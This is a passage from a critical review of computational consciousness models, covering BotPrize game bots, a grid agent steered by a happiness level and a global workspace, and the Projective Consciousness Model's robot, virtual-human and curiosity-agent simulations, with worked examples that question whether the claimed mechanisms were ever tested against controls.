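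When Fountas and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still building the workspace, and only wall-following and shooting worked, using fewer than 2,000 neurons. *Spiking Neural Networks for Human-like Avatar Control in a Simulated Environment* (Fountas, 2011) describes a later version with ten behaviours, including chasing, fleeing, recuperating and making a U-turn. This version finished a close second in the 2011 BotPrize.

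Like CC-Bot2, NeuroBot uses a workspace to select actions. It also does a simple form of appraisal, since its designers planned for it to chase or flee depending on its health and how close enemies are. Fountas compared how NeuroBot, human players and other bots behaved in recorded matches. But the other bots were different programs, and neither team reports testing a version of its bot with the same modules but no workspace.

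### Why seeming human is a different measure

A bot that never misses would win more fights, but it would be easy to recognise as a bot. The BotPrize rewards bots for humanlike mistakes, hesitations and curiosity, whether or not these help them win. To make UT^2 more humanlike for the 2011 contest, its designers relied more on recordings of human players to steer it, and added a module that made it watch other players as a person would, when it would previously have fought them.

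In 2012, according to UT Austin News, judges rated UT^2 and another bot called MirrorBot as human 52 per cent of the time, but the human players only 40 per cent of the time on average, even though the people had full control of their characters. It would be odd to conclude from this that the two bots could control a character better than a person can, or from the 2010 scores that the game's built-in bot controlled its behaviour better than CC-Bot2 did.

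A bot needs a minimum of competence to get a good humanness score. Fountas and colleagues note that a bot that dies immediately has little chance to seem human, and they worry about bots that get stuck in corners or circle a column endlessly, which looks mechanical and is also bad control. Above that minimum, a higher score could mean that the bot plays better, or that it plays worse in a more human way.

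The contest also compared whole programs, which differed in aiming, navigation, their builders' skill and the hours spent on them. UT^2 is a useful comparison because it cycles through a list of behaviour modules instead of broadcasting from a workspace. It lost narrowly to CC-Bot2 in 2010 and passed the test two years later. But the judges and the bots had changed by then, so the results cannot show which architecture is better.

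A more informative experiment would compare CC-Bot2 with a version that keeps its sixteen processors but replaces its two workspaces with a fixed order of priority. Both versions could play the same matches while the experimenters record how long each survives, how often it hits an opponent and how the judges vote. If the workspace version survived longer, that would be evidence that the workspaces improve control, whereas a gain in votes alone would be evidence only about style.

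### An agent that looks for the place where it is happiest

*An artificial consciousness model and its relations with philosophy of mind* (Garrido-Merchan, Molina and Mendoza, 2020) uses a simpler world with a clearer goal. Its agent lives on a square grid, where it must find a good position and stay alive. Every cell has several measurable properties, which could stand for temperature, humidity, light or noise, each with a value between −10 and 10. The agent senses these properties in the four neighbouring cells and has a preference for each property. One preference works like a liking for mild temperatures, in which a value of 0 earns 10 points, 5 earns about 7, and the extremes earn none.

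It has one feeling, a happiness level from 0 to 10 that starts at 5. After each move the agent evaluates one property of its new cell and adjusts its happiness:

happiness after the move = happiness before + reward − fatigue

Fatigue is a small fixed penalty, about 0.1 per step in the first experiments. If happiness falls below 2, the agent shuts down, which the designers treat as death.

The agent chooses each move in two stages. A candidate is a direction paired with a property, such as "left, temperature". With five properties there are 20 candidates, and with a hundred there are 400. The attention module keeps a weight for every candidate and draws two at random, favouring those with higher weights. Only those two enter the workspace. When the agent is close to death, the module instead takes the two candidates with the highest weights.

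The workspace then scores each candidate using three sources: the weight from attention, short-term memory and long-term memory. Short-term memory adds 1 if the candidate recently turned out well and subtracts 1 if it turned out badly. Long-term memory keeps only the most extreme experiences and adds or subtracts 2. Each source has its own weight, which rises when the source's scores prove right and falls when they prove wrong.

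Suppose attention passes on "left, temperature" with a share of 0.6 and "up, light" with 0.4, all three sources have equal weight, and the only relevant memory is a recent good experience with "left, temperature". The scores are then (0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.53 for left and 0.4/3 = 0.13 for up. The agent picks at random in proportion to the scores, so it goes left with 80 per cent probability.

The happiness level changes these odds. If the agent's happiness is low enough to put it at risk, the workspace doubles the better score and halves the worse one, which raises the probability of going left to about 94 per cent. In a critical state it always takes the better option. The agent therefore explores when it is happy and does what has worked before when it is unhappy. Appraisal thus affects its choice of action, because the same two candidates can lead to different choices depending on how the agent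 is doing. But the agent learns the value of a move only after making it, so it has no imagination. Garrido-Merchán, Molina and Mendoza-Soto make this contrast with Shanahan's robot in *A Global Workspace model implementation and its relations with Philosophy of Mind*, a later version of the same work.

The workspace is also unusual because it makes the decisions, whereas Baars's only shares information. The other modules receive mostly the chosen move and its reward, which they use to adjust their weights. Any success would therefore be better evidence for narrow attention combined with a happiness level than for global broadcast.

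Garrido-Merchan and colleagues tested the agent on nine grids, with sides of 20, 100 or 200 cells and 5, 20 or 100 properties. With the first settings, it survived 100 steps on eight of them, and its happiness averaged 7.4 over all nine. In 500-step runs, it also died on a second grid, at step 275. After they adjusted the settings one by one, the agent survived all 500 steps on eight grids, with an average happiness between 9.4 and 9.8. On the ninth, with 100-cell sides and five properties, it died at step 20, two steps later than before.

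Some of this improvement came from making the task easier. The adjustments included cutting fatigue from 0.1 to 0.05 per step, which reduces the agent's loss of happiness by 25 points over 500 steps whatever it does. The agents did worse on new random grids. Across five further sets of nine grids, average survival ranged from 350 to 482 of the 500 steps. Since only death ends a run early, at least one agent must have died in every set.

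The experiment that bears most directly on the workspace varied how many candidates could enter it. The later version gives the averages over the nine grids:

| Candidates admitted | Average happiness | Average steps survived (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.94 | 373 |
| 2 | 8.76 | 431 |
| 3 | 8.68 | 426 |
| 4 | 8.49 | 444 |
| 5 | 8.81 | 435 |

The designers chose two candidates because that number gave the best result on a further measure, the "weighted goodness" of the agent's positions. That measure is hard to interpret because they define a preference of 0 as the worst and 10 as the best, but then treat a low weighted goodness as a success. Happiness is highest with five candidates, and survival is longest with four. These differences are small for a test on nine grids. A single agent that dies at step 20 instead of surviving to step 500 lowers the average survival by 53 steps, which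 is nearly the whole difference between one candidate and two.

Even five candidates is a narrow bottleneck when there are 20 to 400 to choose from. Garrido-Merchán and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was useful because, without it, the agent would explore too much and take longer to compute each step. Both predictions are reasonable, but the researchers never tested them by running the agent with all candidates admitted. Within the range they did test, going from one candidate to five raised the computing time only from 1.09 to 1.18 milliseconds per step.

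The designers varied the settings of attention, happiness, the memories and the workspace, but never switched any of them off in an experiment. They still credit the agent's results to its feelings, its attention and its two memories. They could test each claim by rerunning the agent on the same grids with the happiness level's influence fixed at "content", with the memories emptied, or with every candidate let into the workspace.

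The lack of a control agent matters a great deal in this world because the designers gave neighbouring cells similar values, so a step in a good direction is likely to lead to another good step. A much simpler agent might also do well if it just kept going while the rewards were good and turned when they were not.

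## Robots steered by a simulated first-person perspective

NeuroBot represented its arena from its own position, but its designers never tested what that perspective added to its play. David Rudrauf and his colleagues at the University of Geneva built a theory of behaviour, the Projective Consciousness Model, around such a perspective. An agent following this model represents the world roughly as a person sees it, with distant things looking small. It chooses its moves according to how large the things it likes and dislikes would look afterwards. In *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (2021), Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the model to control pairs of simulated robots, then replayed some of the results on real ones. They claim that the robots' behaviour follows principles that also govern consciousness, but not that the robots are conscious.

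### Why the agent sees in perspective

In *The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood*, Williford, Bennequin and colleagues (2018) write that people experience space as arranged around a point of view and ending in a horizon, where parallel lines such as railway tracks seem to meet. The Euclidean space of school geometry has no special centre and no horizon, so they conclude that the space of experience must have a different structure. They take this structure from projective geometry, the mathematics of perspective drawing, and call their three-dimensional version the Field of Consciousness.

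An agent can shift this field away from its body, either to the far side of an obstacle, to work out how the world would look from there, or to the position of another agent. The model therefore uses one operation for perceiving the world, imagining the result of a move and taking another agent's point of view.

Williford and colleagues also think that the perspective is essential to controlling behaviour, because a body can be in only one place at a time and has to deal with the world from there. This is true of every robot, but a robot can also calculate an object's distance and direction by subtracting its own position from the object's, without representing distant objects as smaller. So even if people do experience space in perspective, whether this shrinking improves control is a separate question.

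Rudrauf and colleagues describe the Field of Consciousness as a global workspace because it brings together perception, memory, preferences and planning. Their program has little else in common with the workspaces of the earlier agents. No modules compete to enter the field, and every object or agent adds its own term to the calculation, so there is no bottleneck. The simulations therefore provide some evidence about whether a perspective is useful, but very little about whether a workspace is.

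### How things shrink with distance

Suppose that an object lies z units ahead of the agent, x units to one side and y units up. The Field of Consciousness moves it to a new position:

(x, y, z) → (x, y, z) / (cz + 1)

The constant c sets how quickly things shrink. Rudrauf and colleagues call 1/c the depth of field and fix it at 10 in every simulation. A point 10 units ahead therefore appears at a depth of 10/2 = 5, and a point 30 units ahead at 30/4 = 7.5. Every point appears at a depth of less than 10, however far away it is, so the field compresses all the space in front of the agent into a slab 10 units deep.

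The formula follows from four conditions that Rudrauf and colleagues place on a projective transformation of three-dimensional space, which can be written as a grid of 16 numbers. The transformation must keep the agent at the centre, preserve the up-down, left-right and front-back axes, send nothing in front of the agent to infinity, and leave nearby things at their ordinary size. These conditions fix every number in the grid except c.

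An object that faces the agent squarely then shrinks according to a simple law:

apparent size / true size = 1/(cz + 1)

An object appears at half its true width and height at a distance of 10, and at a quarter at 30. Depth along the line of sight shrinks by the square of this fraction, so the volume of a small object shrinks by the fourth power. At a distance of 10, it has a sixteenth of its true volume.

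Rudrauf and colleagues connect this law to a 1982 experiment in which Teghtsoonian and Frost found that people's reported fear of a snake fell roughly in inverse proportion to its distance. They suggest that people appraise a threat by how large it appears in the Field of Consciousness rather than by its estimated distance. They assume that the same holds for things people like, but leave testing this to future studies.

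The match with the snake experiment is weaker than it looks. Under a strict inverse law, doubling the distance halves the effect. In the model, going from 10 to 20 units lowers apparent size by only a third, and going from 1 to 2 units lowers it by about 8 per cent. The formula comes close to an inverse law only well beyond 10 units. The program also measures size by volume, which falls with the fourth power of distance. Rudrauf and colleagues take the fourth root to agree with the experiment. The usual way to turn a volume into a length is to take the cube root, which at long range would make apparent size fall faster than the inverse law.

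### From apparent size to a move

Each agent has a preference p, between 0 and 1, for every object and for the other agent. A preference of 0.5 is neutral, and "likes" and "dislikes" mean only that p is above or below that. The perceived value of an object is a weighted average of its preference and the neutral value, which comes to

perceived value = 0.5 + w(p − 0.5)

The weight w is the object's apparent size, as a share of the whole field, multiplied by an attention factor that falls from 1 at the centre of view towards 0 at the edges. A liked object has a value close to p when it appears large, and an almost neutral value when it is far away or off to the side. This gives the agent a reason to approach what it likes and move away from what it dislikes.

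The agent also tracks its uncertainty about each object, on a scale from 0 to 1. Uncertainty grows with distance and with the angle from the centre of view, just as human sight is less sharp away from the centre. For an object straight ahead at distance d, it is 1 − 2/d, which gives 0.5 at 4 units and 0.9 at 20. Because d is ordinary distance, this part of the model does not use projective geometry.

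The program then turns value and uncertainty into a bell curve over the range from 0 to 1. The curve, Q, has its centre at the perceived value, and its width grows with uncertainty. The program compares Q with an ideal curve, P, which is narrow and lies close to 1. The measure of how far they differ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard quantity in information theory:

D(Q‖P) = ∫ Q(v) ln(Q(v)/P(v)) dv

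The cost is zero when the curves are identical and grows as they separate. Since P is narrow, a wide curve tends to have a higher cost than a narrow one with the same centre, so the agent can lower its cost by getting a better look at something. Rudrauf and colleagues describe this as a form of curiosity. They call the cost "free energy", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains act to minimise surprise, although their method of choosing actions differs from his.

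For each move it could make next (stepping in some direction, turning, or staying still), the agent works out how the Field of Consciousness would look afterwards and averages the cost over all the objects and agents in it. It can look several steps ahead in the same way, and the number of steps is its depth of look-ahead. It averages the cost along every possible sequence of moves, makes the first move of the sequence with the lowest average, and then starts again. With eight possible moves, a depth of three gives 512 sequences.

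An example with invented numbers shows why depth matters. A robot faces a disliked cube (p = 0.1) 20 units ahead, with a liked cube (p = 0.9) 20 units beyond it. An object at distance zero has size 1, objects behind the robot have no weight, and the ideal curve peaks at 0.9. If all the curves are normal curves with a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty for an object reduces to (0.9 − perceived value)²/0.08.

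If the robot turned its back on both cubes, each would have the neutral value of 0.5 and a cost of 0.16/0.08 = 2, so the average cost would be 2 at every step. It could instead go round the disliked cube in steps of 10 units, keeping the liked one in the centre of its view. After the first step, the disliked cube is 10 units ahead and looks half its size. It is also slightly off centre, with an attention factor of 0.8, so its weight is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Its perceived value is 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.34, and its cost is 0.56²/0.08 = 3.92. After the second step, the cube is beside the robot, at the edge of its view, with an attention factor of 0.25. After the third, it is behind the robot.

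| Step of the detour | Disliked cube: weight, value, cost | Liked cube: weight, value, cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.34, 3.92 | 0.25, 0.60, 1.13 | 2.52 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.40, 3.13 | 0.33, 0.63, 0.89 | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0, 0.50, 2.00 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.50 | 1.25 |

The robot chooses the option with the lower average value. When it looks one step ahead, the detour comes to 2.52 and turning away to 2.00, so it turns away. With two steps, the detour averages 2.26, which is still too high. With three, it averages 1.93, so the robot sets off around the obstacle.

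### Four situations for two robots

Rudrauf and colleagues tested the model in a simulated room with two cubes and two agents, and studied the behaviour of one agent, the subject. They ran each situation 100 times for 70 steps, each time from different starting positions, and used the same 100 starting positions for every condition within a situation. They compared the conditions over roughly the last ten steps.

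The obstacle situation resembles the example above. The subject starts close to a disliked cube (0.1) and faces it, with a liked cube (0.75) farther away behind the disliked one. Rudrauf and colleagues varied only the depth of look-ahead, from one to three. As depth increased, the subject ended up closer to the liked cube, looked at it more directly and had a lower cost. In the illustrated examples, the subject fled from the disliked cube at depths one and two and went round it at depth three, where its cost rose while it passed the obstacle and then fell below that of the other agents.

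This is the best-controlled result of the four. Shanahan ran his robot without a comparison agent, whereas here the same agent faces the same 100 starts with short and long rehearsal, and does better with long rehearsal. The significance tests add little, because running more trials can make the p-value of a simulated difference smaller. Rudrauf and colleagues say that the differences were obviously going to be significant. But the result is evidence for planning ahead, which would help any agent in this room if a good place lay behind a bad one.

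In the shared attention situation, the subject starts with a preference of 0.9 for cube 2 and 0.3 for cube 1, while the other agent likes cube 1. In one condition, neither agent takes the other's perspective, and the subject goes to cube 2 and stays there, which Rudrauf and colleagues compare to the restricted interests of some autistic people. In the other condition, the subject uses theory of mind to work out what the other agent wants and believes and to predict what it will do. The subject first approaches cube 2, then turns to cube 1 and ends up looking at it together with the other agent.

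The subject ended up slightly worse off by its own measure when it used theory of mind to take the other's view. Its final cost was higher (p = 0.0001), and its valence, the difference between the positive and negative emotion it expresses, was slightly lower (p = 0.02). Rudrauf and colleagues conclude that theory of mind has this drawback because it makes the subject's situation more complex and uncertain and forces it to change its behaviour. Shared attention brought no gain in control in this simulation, though it may be a healthy sign in an infant.

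It is also unclear whether perspective taking caused the shift. The condition with theory of mind switched on both the prediction of the other agent's behaviour and that agent's influence on the subject's preferences, and the influence alone might have been enough. In the published settings, the subject's new preferences at each step are about 93 per cent its old ones and 7 per cent those it attributes to the other agent. The attributed preferences start at 0.9 for cube 1 and 0.5 for cube 2, and if they stay fixed, the subject comes to prefer cube 1 after 13 steps. An agent that could not imagine another's view would also change cubes if it updated its preferences in this way.

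The social avoidance situation is meant as a toy model of social anxiety disorder. The subject likes cube 1, and the other agent likes cube 2 and is neutral about the subject. In the calm condition, the subject goes to its cube. In the wary condition, it believes the other agent dislikes it and takes a detour to the cube that keeps it out of the other's direct view. In the anxious condition, it also imagines that the other is always facing it, wherever the other is really looking, and it runs away and never reaches the cube. Cost rose from the calm condition to the anxious one.

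The subject was so easily put off because of its settings. In the calm condition it gave no weight to the cost it imagined for the other agent, but in the wary and anxious conditions it gave that cost 12.5 times the weight of its own. The most informative comparison is between the wary and anxious subjects, which differ only in where the imagined field of the other agent points. Changing this made the subject flee instead of taking a detour. In this model, then, an agent's behaviour depends on whom it imagines the other to be looking at, but the comparison does not test whether the imagined perspective has to be projective.

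The last situation adapts the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to predict where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was out. Both agents like cube 2 (0.7) and are neutral about cube 1, and the cubes look identical. The subject dislikes the other agent and wrongly believes that the other dislikes it too, so it avoids cube 2 when it expects the other to go there. After 30 steps, the experimenters return the agents to their starting places and swap the cubes. If both agents see the swap, the subject still avoids cube 2. If the experimenters first turn the other agent round so that it misses the swap, the subject predicts that the other will go to the wrong cube, and takes cube 2 for itself. The subject's cost was lower when the other agent missed the swap (p = 0.0000002).

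To do this the subject has to keep two records of where the cubes are, its own and the one it attributes to the other agent, and plan with both. Keeping the second record improves the subject's outcome as well as making it look more human, but a planner that stored both records as points on an ordinary map would have the same advantage.

### Virtual people at the vending machines

The later paper *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans for Immersive Psychological Research* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perhtuis and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to virtual people with facial expressions instead of robots. Two characters start on opposite sides of a building and must choose between two coffee machines, one at each end. Both slightly prefer the better machine (0.60 against 0.55), but they strongly want to avoid each other and cannot see each other until they arrive.

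A character's best choice depends on the other character's order of theory of mind. A character of order 0 ignores the other and goes to the better machine. One of order 1 expects this and goes to the worse machine. One of order 2 can consider that the other may be of order 0 or order 1. In one run, the subject assumes that the other is of order 0 and goes to the worse machine. The other is actually of order 1 and goes there too. The subject compares the other's position with the position it would have predicted for each order, revises its assumption, and has the better machine to itself in the second trial.

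A character that never runs into the other has no reason to revise anything. In one supplementary run, the subject got the better machine to itself even though it was wrong about both the other's order and the other's feelings towards it, because the two errors cancelled out.

This study involved no human participants, and the program was too slow for most real-time use. The study also gives little evidence about the effect of the simulated perspective. The characters started at equal distances from the two machines because the model would otherwise have favoured the nearer one, so neither machine had an advantage in apparent size at the start. Rudrauf and colleagues note that their results agree with those of earlier programs in which agents model one another recursively, and that those programs did not try to model consciousness.

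### Whether the perspective does the work

Across the four robot situations, the researchers varied how far the subject looked ahead, what it believed, and how much the other agent influenced it. They did not vary the perspective, since every agent in every condition had a Field of Consciousness with the same depth of field. The results show that an agent with this perspective can go round obstacles and exploit false beliefs, and that planning and beliefs affect how well it does so. Because there was no control agent without the perspective, the results do not show that it contributed anything.

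Rudrauf and colleagues argue that the projective framework affected the agents' behaviour more than the details of the cost and emotion formulas did, because the behaviour stayed much the same across several versions of those formulas. But to support that inference, they would need a version that keeps the formulas and changes the framework. The exhaustive search or the preferences they gave the agents could equally have kept the behaviour stable. They claim no superiority over reinforcement learning or other standard methods, and they accept that many different algorithms could produce the same behaviour.

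The physical robots do not strengthen the case. They were Cozmos, small toy robots with a camera and a display for a face. The researchers wrote software that could connect them to the model directly, but the search was too slow for real time when the agent looked more than two steps ahead. So they ran the simulations offline and sent the recorded movements to the robots for "illustration purposes only". Replaying these movements did not test whether the model could judge distances, keep a cube in sight or change its plan when a wheel slipped. The simulated agents had also received exact coordinates for everything in view.

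A further problem, which Rudrauf and colleagues do not discuss, is that a second controller could make exactly the same choices without a Field of Consciousness. This controller stores everything in ordinary coordinates. To evaluate a small object, it works out how far ahead the object lies, divides the object's size by cz + 1, and uses the result in the same formula for perceived value. For a larger object, it divides the volume of each small part by (cz + 1)⁴, adds up the results, and takes the fourth root, which gives exactly the apparent size that the field would have given.

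The attention factor depends on how far off centre the object appears, which is x/(cz + 1) to the side and y/(cz + 1) up, so computing it takes only ordinary coordinates and division. The uncertainty calculation needs no change because the original program already uses ordinary distance. To simulate the other agent's view, the second controller does the same calculations from that agent's position.

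The two controllers therefore have the same numbers for every object after every imagined move, give each sequence of moves the same cost, and choose the same first move. From the same starting positions, and with the same random tie-breaks, they would follow the same paths in all 100 trials of all four situations. The example with two cubes already works this way, since its weights came from dividing by 2, 3 and 4, without a transformed space.

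The second controller arguably still has a perspective, in the form of a formula. It has to know what lies ahead of it, so it represents the world around its own position, and its weighting makes near things count for more, as they do in a perspective drawing. But the argument does rule out a special role for the projective space, because the distance weighting produces the behaviour and could come from somewhere else. For example, a designer might give distant threats less weight because they take longer to arrive, without any theory of consciousness. The argument also differs from the unfolding argument, where the feedforward twin may need far more neurons, because here the second controller is no bigger than the first.

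The choice of weighting can still change what the robot does. Suppose that in the example apparent size halved with every 10 units of distance, so that it was 0.5 at 10 units, 0.25 at 20 and 0.125 at 30. The model's own law gives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. With the faster decline, the distant cube attracts the robot less, the three-step detour averages 2.03 instead of 1.93, and the robot turns away. An experiment could run the obstacle situation with several weightings, including none, to see which agents get past the cube. If the projective law did better than the others over many different rooms, that would be evidence that it is a good law for control, but it would not show that an agent needs an inner space to apply it.

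### The aim of the model

Rudrauf and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that they wanted to reproduce the inner workings of the human mind, including its mistakes, rather than build the best controller. They think we should judge such a model by how it arrives at its predictions as well as by how accurate they are, since a program that beats people at a game may work nothing like a person. They also stress that every part of their model has a psychological meaning. In the avoidance situation, for instance, a reader can trace the subject's flight to its belief that the other agent is always facing it, which would be much harder with a large trained network.

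The reply is fair about interpretability, and the explicit settings let us see above that a 7 per cent influence might explain the change of cubes. But the second controller has the same settings and is just as easy to interpret. To prefer the Field of Consciousness to it, we would need data from people showing that they really work that way.

There is some evidence from human participants about perception. In *The Projective Consciousness Model*, a review of their own work, Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2023) describe a virtual-reality experiment on the Moon illusion, in which the Moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky. Participants adjusted one moon to match the apparent size of another at various heights, and the model predicted their settings better than a straight line did. This supports a projective account of apparent size, although a straight line is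 a weak alternative to compare it with. The experiment does not show that apparent size determines where people go. The researchers have not yet compared the movements of their robots or virtual people with those of human participants in the same situations.

They do say that the robot simulations could have falsified the theory, because the projective principles came from descriptions of experience and agents that followed them might not have shown the expected behaviour. Falsification was unlikely, however, because they set the preferences and influences separately for each situation with that behaviour in mind. The other agent's influence on the subject's actions was zero at the obstacle, 6 times the subject's own in the false-belief test and 12.5 times in the avoidance test. If the simulations had failed, they would have been at least as likely to change these settings as to change the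 theory.

In the review, Rudrauf and colleagues also suggest that a projective inner space could remove the need for the objective map that robots typically use, which gives exact positions and distances in their surroundings. If so, the perspective would be useful in itself. The robot simulations cannot test this, because the program keeps a map in ordinary coordinates and derives the Field of Consciousness from it. To connect the real robots, the researchers also gave them a shared coordinate system based on printed markers. A test would have to change only the geometry, as the same group later did when it compared projective and Euclidean inner spaces in an agent that searches for an object.

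## Projective versus Euclidean internal space in an exploring agent

*Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2025) compares two simulated agents that search for an object. The agents have the same drive but represent the object's position in different geometries. One uses a projective space, in which distant things shrink as they do in the Field of Consciousness of Rudrauf and colleagues. The other uses a Euclidean space. The projective agent walks up to the object, while the Euclidean agent stays where it is. The researchers count this as further support for the Projective Consciousness Model. But changing the geometry also changed what the agent assumes about its sensor, and that is enough to explain the difference.

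### Curiosity as expected information

Neither agent has any preferences. Each chooses the move with the highest epistemic value, which is the amount it expects to learn about the object's position from its next observation. The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution q(x) over positions x. An observation y turns this into a new distribution p(x|y), and the Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the beliefs have shifted. Epistemic value is the average shift over all the observations the agent might make:

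C = ∫ p(y) ∫ p(x|y) ln( p(x|y) / q(x) ) dx dy

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four boxes. A look that reveals the right box provides ln 4, or 1.39, nats of information. A nat is a unit like the bit, but based on natural logarithms. A look that reveals only which pair of boxes to search provides 0.69 nats, and a look that cannot change the agent's beliefs provides none. This quantity is the mutual information between the object's position and the observation.

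Epistemic value comes from active inference, the framework built on Friston's free energy theory, in which agents usually weigh information against their goals. An agent that maximises epistemic value is curious in a functional sense, because it goes where it expects to learn something, without any reward for finding the object. Other definitions of curiosity can lead to the opposite behaviour. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, describe an agent in an arena where strong winds disturb its sensor. The agent goes to the windiest parts if it seeks uncertainty, but prefers the calm parts if it seeks information, because its measurements are more accurate there.

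### How a move changes the beliefs

Both agents describe the object's position relative to their own bodies, so every move changes the coordinates of each place they believe the object might be. When the Euclidean agent steps forward 5 units, it subtracts 5 from the object's distance, and its belief distribution shifts closer without changing shape.

The projective agent stores a distance z as z/(γz + 1), which is the robots' formula with the shrinking constant c renamed γ. If γ = 0.1 and the agent believes the object is between 9 and 11 units ahead, that range takes up 0.50 units of its internal space. After the agent steps 5 units forward, the range is 4 to 6 and takes up 0.89 units. The agent is no less certain about the object's real position, but its belief now covers nearly twice as much internal space.

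This matters because Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues define the sensor's error in internal space. In their theorem, the agent assumes that an observation is equally likely to fall anywhere within a fixed internal distance ε of the object's true position. An error of fixed size blurs a wide distribution less than a narrow one, so the agent expects to learn more from close up. Ruet, Yan and colleagues write in *Exploring how the geometry of the representation space influences curiosity-based exploration*, a poster on the same work, that getting closer magnifies the beliefs and evidence becomes more valuable.

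A one-dimensional case with bell curves makes the difference concrete. If the belief has a standard deviation of s and the sensor error has a standard deviation of σ, the expected gain is

½ ln(1 + s²/σ²)

Suppose the object is probably 10 units away, with s = 1, and both agents' sensors have an error of 1 unit at that distance. The projective space compresses depth at that distance by a factor of (0.1 × 10 + 1)² = 4, so the projective agent's belief and sensor error both have a standard deviation of 0.25 internal units. As the agent moves, the error stays at 0.25 but the width of the belief changes. The figures below are approximate because they assume uniform compression across the belief.

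| Distance to the object after the move | Projective agent: width of belief, expected gain | Euclidean agent: width of belief, expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44, 0.71 nats | 1, 0.35 nats |
| 10 (no move) | 0.25, 0.35 nats | 1, 0.35 nats |
| 15 | 0.16, 0.17 nats | 1, 0.35 nats |

The projective agent expects to learn twice as much by halving its distance, while the Euclidean agent has no reason to prefer any of the three places.

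### What the two agents do

At each step, the agent calculates the epistemic value of every available move, looking only one step ahead. It then makes the move with the highest value, observes the object and updates its beliefs.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove a theorem about each geometry. In the Euclidean case, a move shifts or turns a region of radius ε without resizing it, so every move has the same epistemic value. The theorem states that the agent stays still, but the proof establishes only that staying still scores as well as any other choice, such as walking to the object or wandering at random. The simulated agent stays still because the researchers programmed it to do so whenever the values of the other moves were within 0.0001 of the value of staying still.

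The projective case needs more assumptions: the agent has a finite set of moves, it faces the object after every move, and ε is small enough. The agent therefore knows which way to look but not exactly where the object is. For small ε, the epistemic value is highest where the region around the object shrinks least, which is as close to the object as possible. The agent therefore always picks the move that brings it nearest.

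In the simulation, the agent started 2 units from the object. At each of 20 steps, it could stay still or move a fixed distance in any of eight directions. A projective transformation distorts a bell curve into another shape, so the program replaced the result with a bell curve of the same mean and variance. The projective agent still approached the object, while the Euclidean agent never moved. The researchers also placed the object at positions on a 20 × 20 grid around the agent and calculated the value of each first move. The average value for the projective agent was highest in the direction of the object and fell on either side, while for the Euclidean agent it was the same in every direction.

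The projective agent's highest average value was also much greater than the Euclidean agent's, but this difference means little because the same ε represents different real errors in the two spaces.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues did not report how accurately either agent located the object, so the experiment shows that behaviour changed but not that control improved. In their algorithm, each observation is the object's exact position in internal coordinates, and the noise exists only in the agent's assumptions about its sensor, so walking closer could not produce a better measurement. For a robot whose sensor is equally accurate at every distance, the Euclidean agent's choice would be the sensible one because it saves battery power without losing information.

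### Two objects and a narrow view

In a further simulation, the agent could now turn as well as move. There were two objects, each about 0.9 units away, and the agent's field of view was so narrow that it could observe only the one it was facing. The researchers varied γ from 0, which makes the space Euclidean, to 1, and ε from 0.1 to 1, and ran the agent for 40 steps.

The Euclidean agent never approached either object, but it turned back and forth between them more often than any projective agent did. It did so because looking at an object reduces the information that another look would give. Each belief started with a variance of 0.01. With ε = 0.1 the sensor's variance is also 0.01, so a first look gives 0.35 nats in each dimension. That look halves the variance of the belief, so a second look at the same object would give only 0.20 nats. Looking at the other object would still give 0.35,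 so the agent turns to it.

In the projective agent, approaching an object magnifies the belief about it and offsets some of this decline. With a larger γ, the agent therefore kept its attention on one object for longer. Agents that switched between objects more often tended to reach more of them, but those that switched most often turned away before arriving. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues suggest that γ works like a setting for attention, from underfocused to overfocused. The interpretation is neat, but reaching an object is an odd measure of success for agents whose only goal is to locate objects. The Euclidean agent scored zero on this measure even though it looked at both objects.

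The Euclidean agent's turning is also evidence that curiosity does not need a projective space. Once the sensor's information depended on which way the agent faced, the Euclidean agent turned to get that information. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues themselves expected a Euclidean agent with limited sight to look around until it found the object and then stop.

The narrow view is a little like the bottleneck of a global workspace, but it limits only what the agent can see. Beliefs about both objects stay fully available when the agent chooses its next move. As in the robot simulations, no modules compete for entry or receive a broadcast. The researchers varied γ and ε, which are not properties of a workspace.

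### Whether the geometry or the sensor makes the agent approach

Perspective as such cannot explain the difference, because both agents have one. Only the shrinking with distance distinguishes the projective agent.

Shrinking alone cannot explain it either. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information* that mutual information stays the same under any smooth one-to-one relabelling of either variable. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* (2024) likewise states that the information an experiment provides does not depend on how we parametrise the unknowns. Converting metres into projective units is such a relabelling, so if the researchers had taken one physical sensor and written its errors in projective coordinates, every move would have had the same epistemic value as in Euclidean coordinates.

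They instead used the same ε in both spaces, which gave the agents different sensors. A fixed error in projective space corresponds to a real error that grows with distance. In the example above, 0.25 internal units is 0.56 real units at a distance of 5, 1 at 10 and 1.56 at 15. With these errors, the Euclidean agent's expected gains become 0.71, 0.35 and 0.17 nats, the same as the projective agent's, and it approaches the object. If the full error distribution were translated this way, the two agents would make the same choices at every step, as the two controllers did in the robot simulations.

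There are therefore four combinations to consider:

| Assumed sensor error | Euclidean space | Projective space |
|---|---|---|
| The same real size at every distance | All moves tie | All moves tie |
| Larger at greater distances | The agent approaches | The agent approaches |

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both sensor and geometry. Behaviour differs between the sensors (rows) but not between the geometries (columns), so they attributed an effect of the sensor to the geometry.

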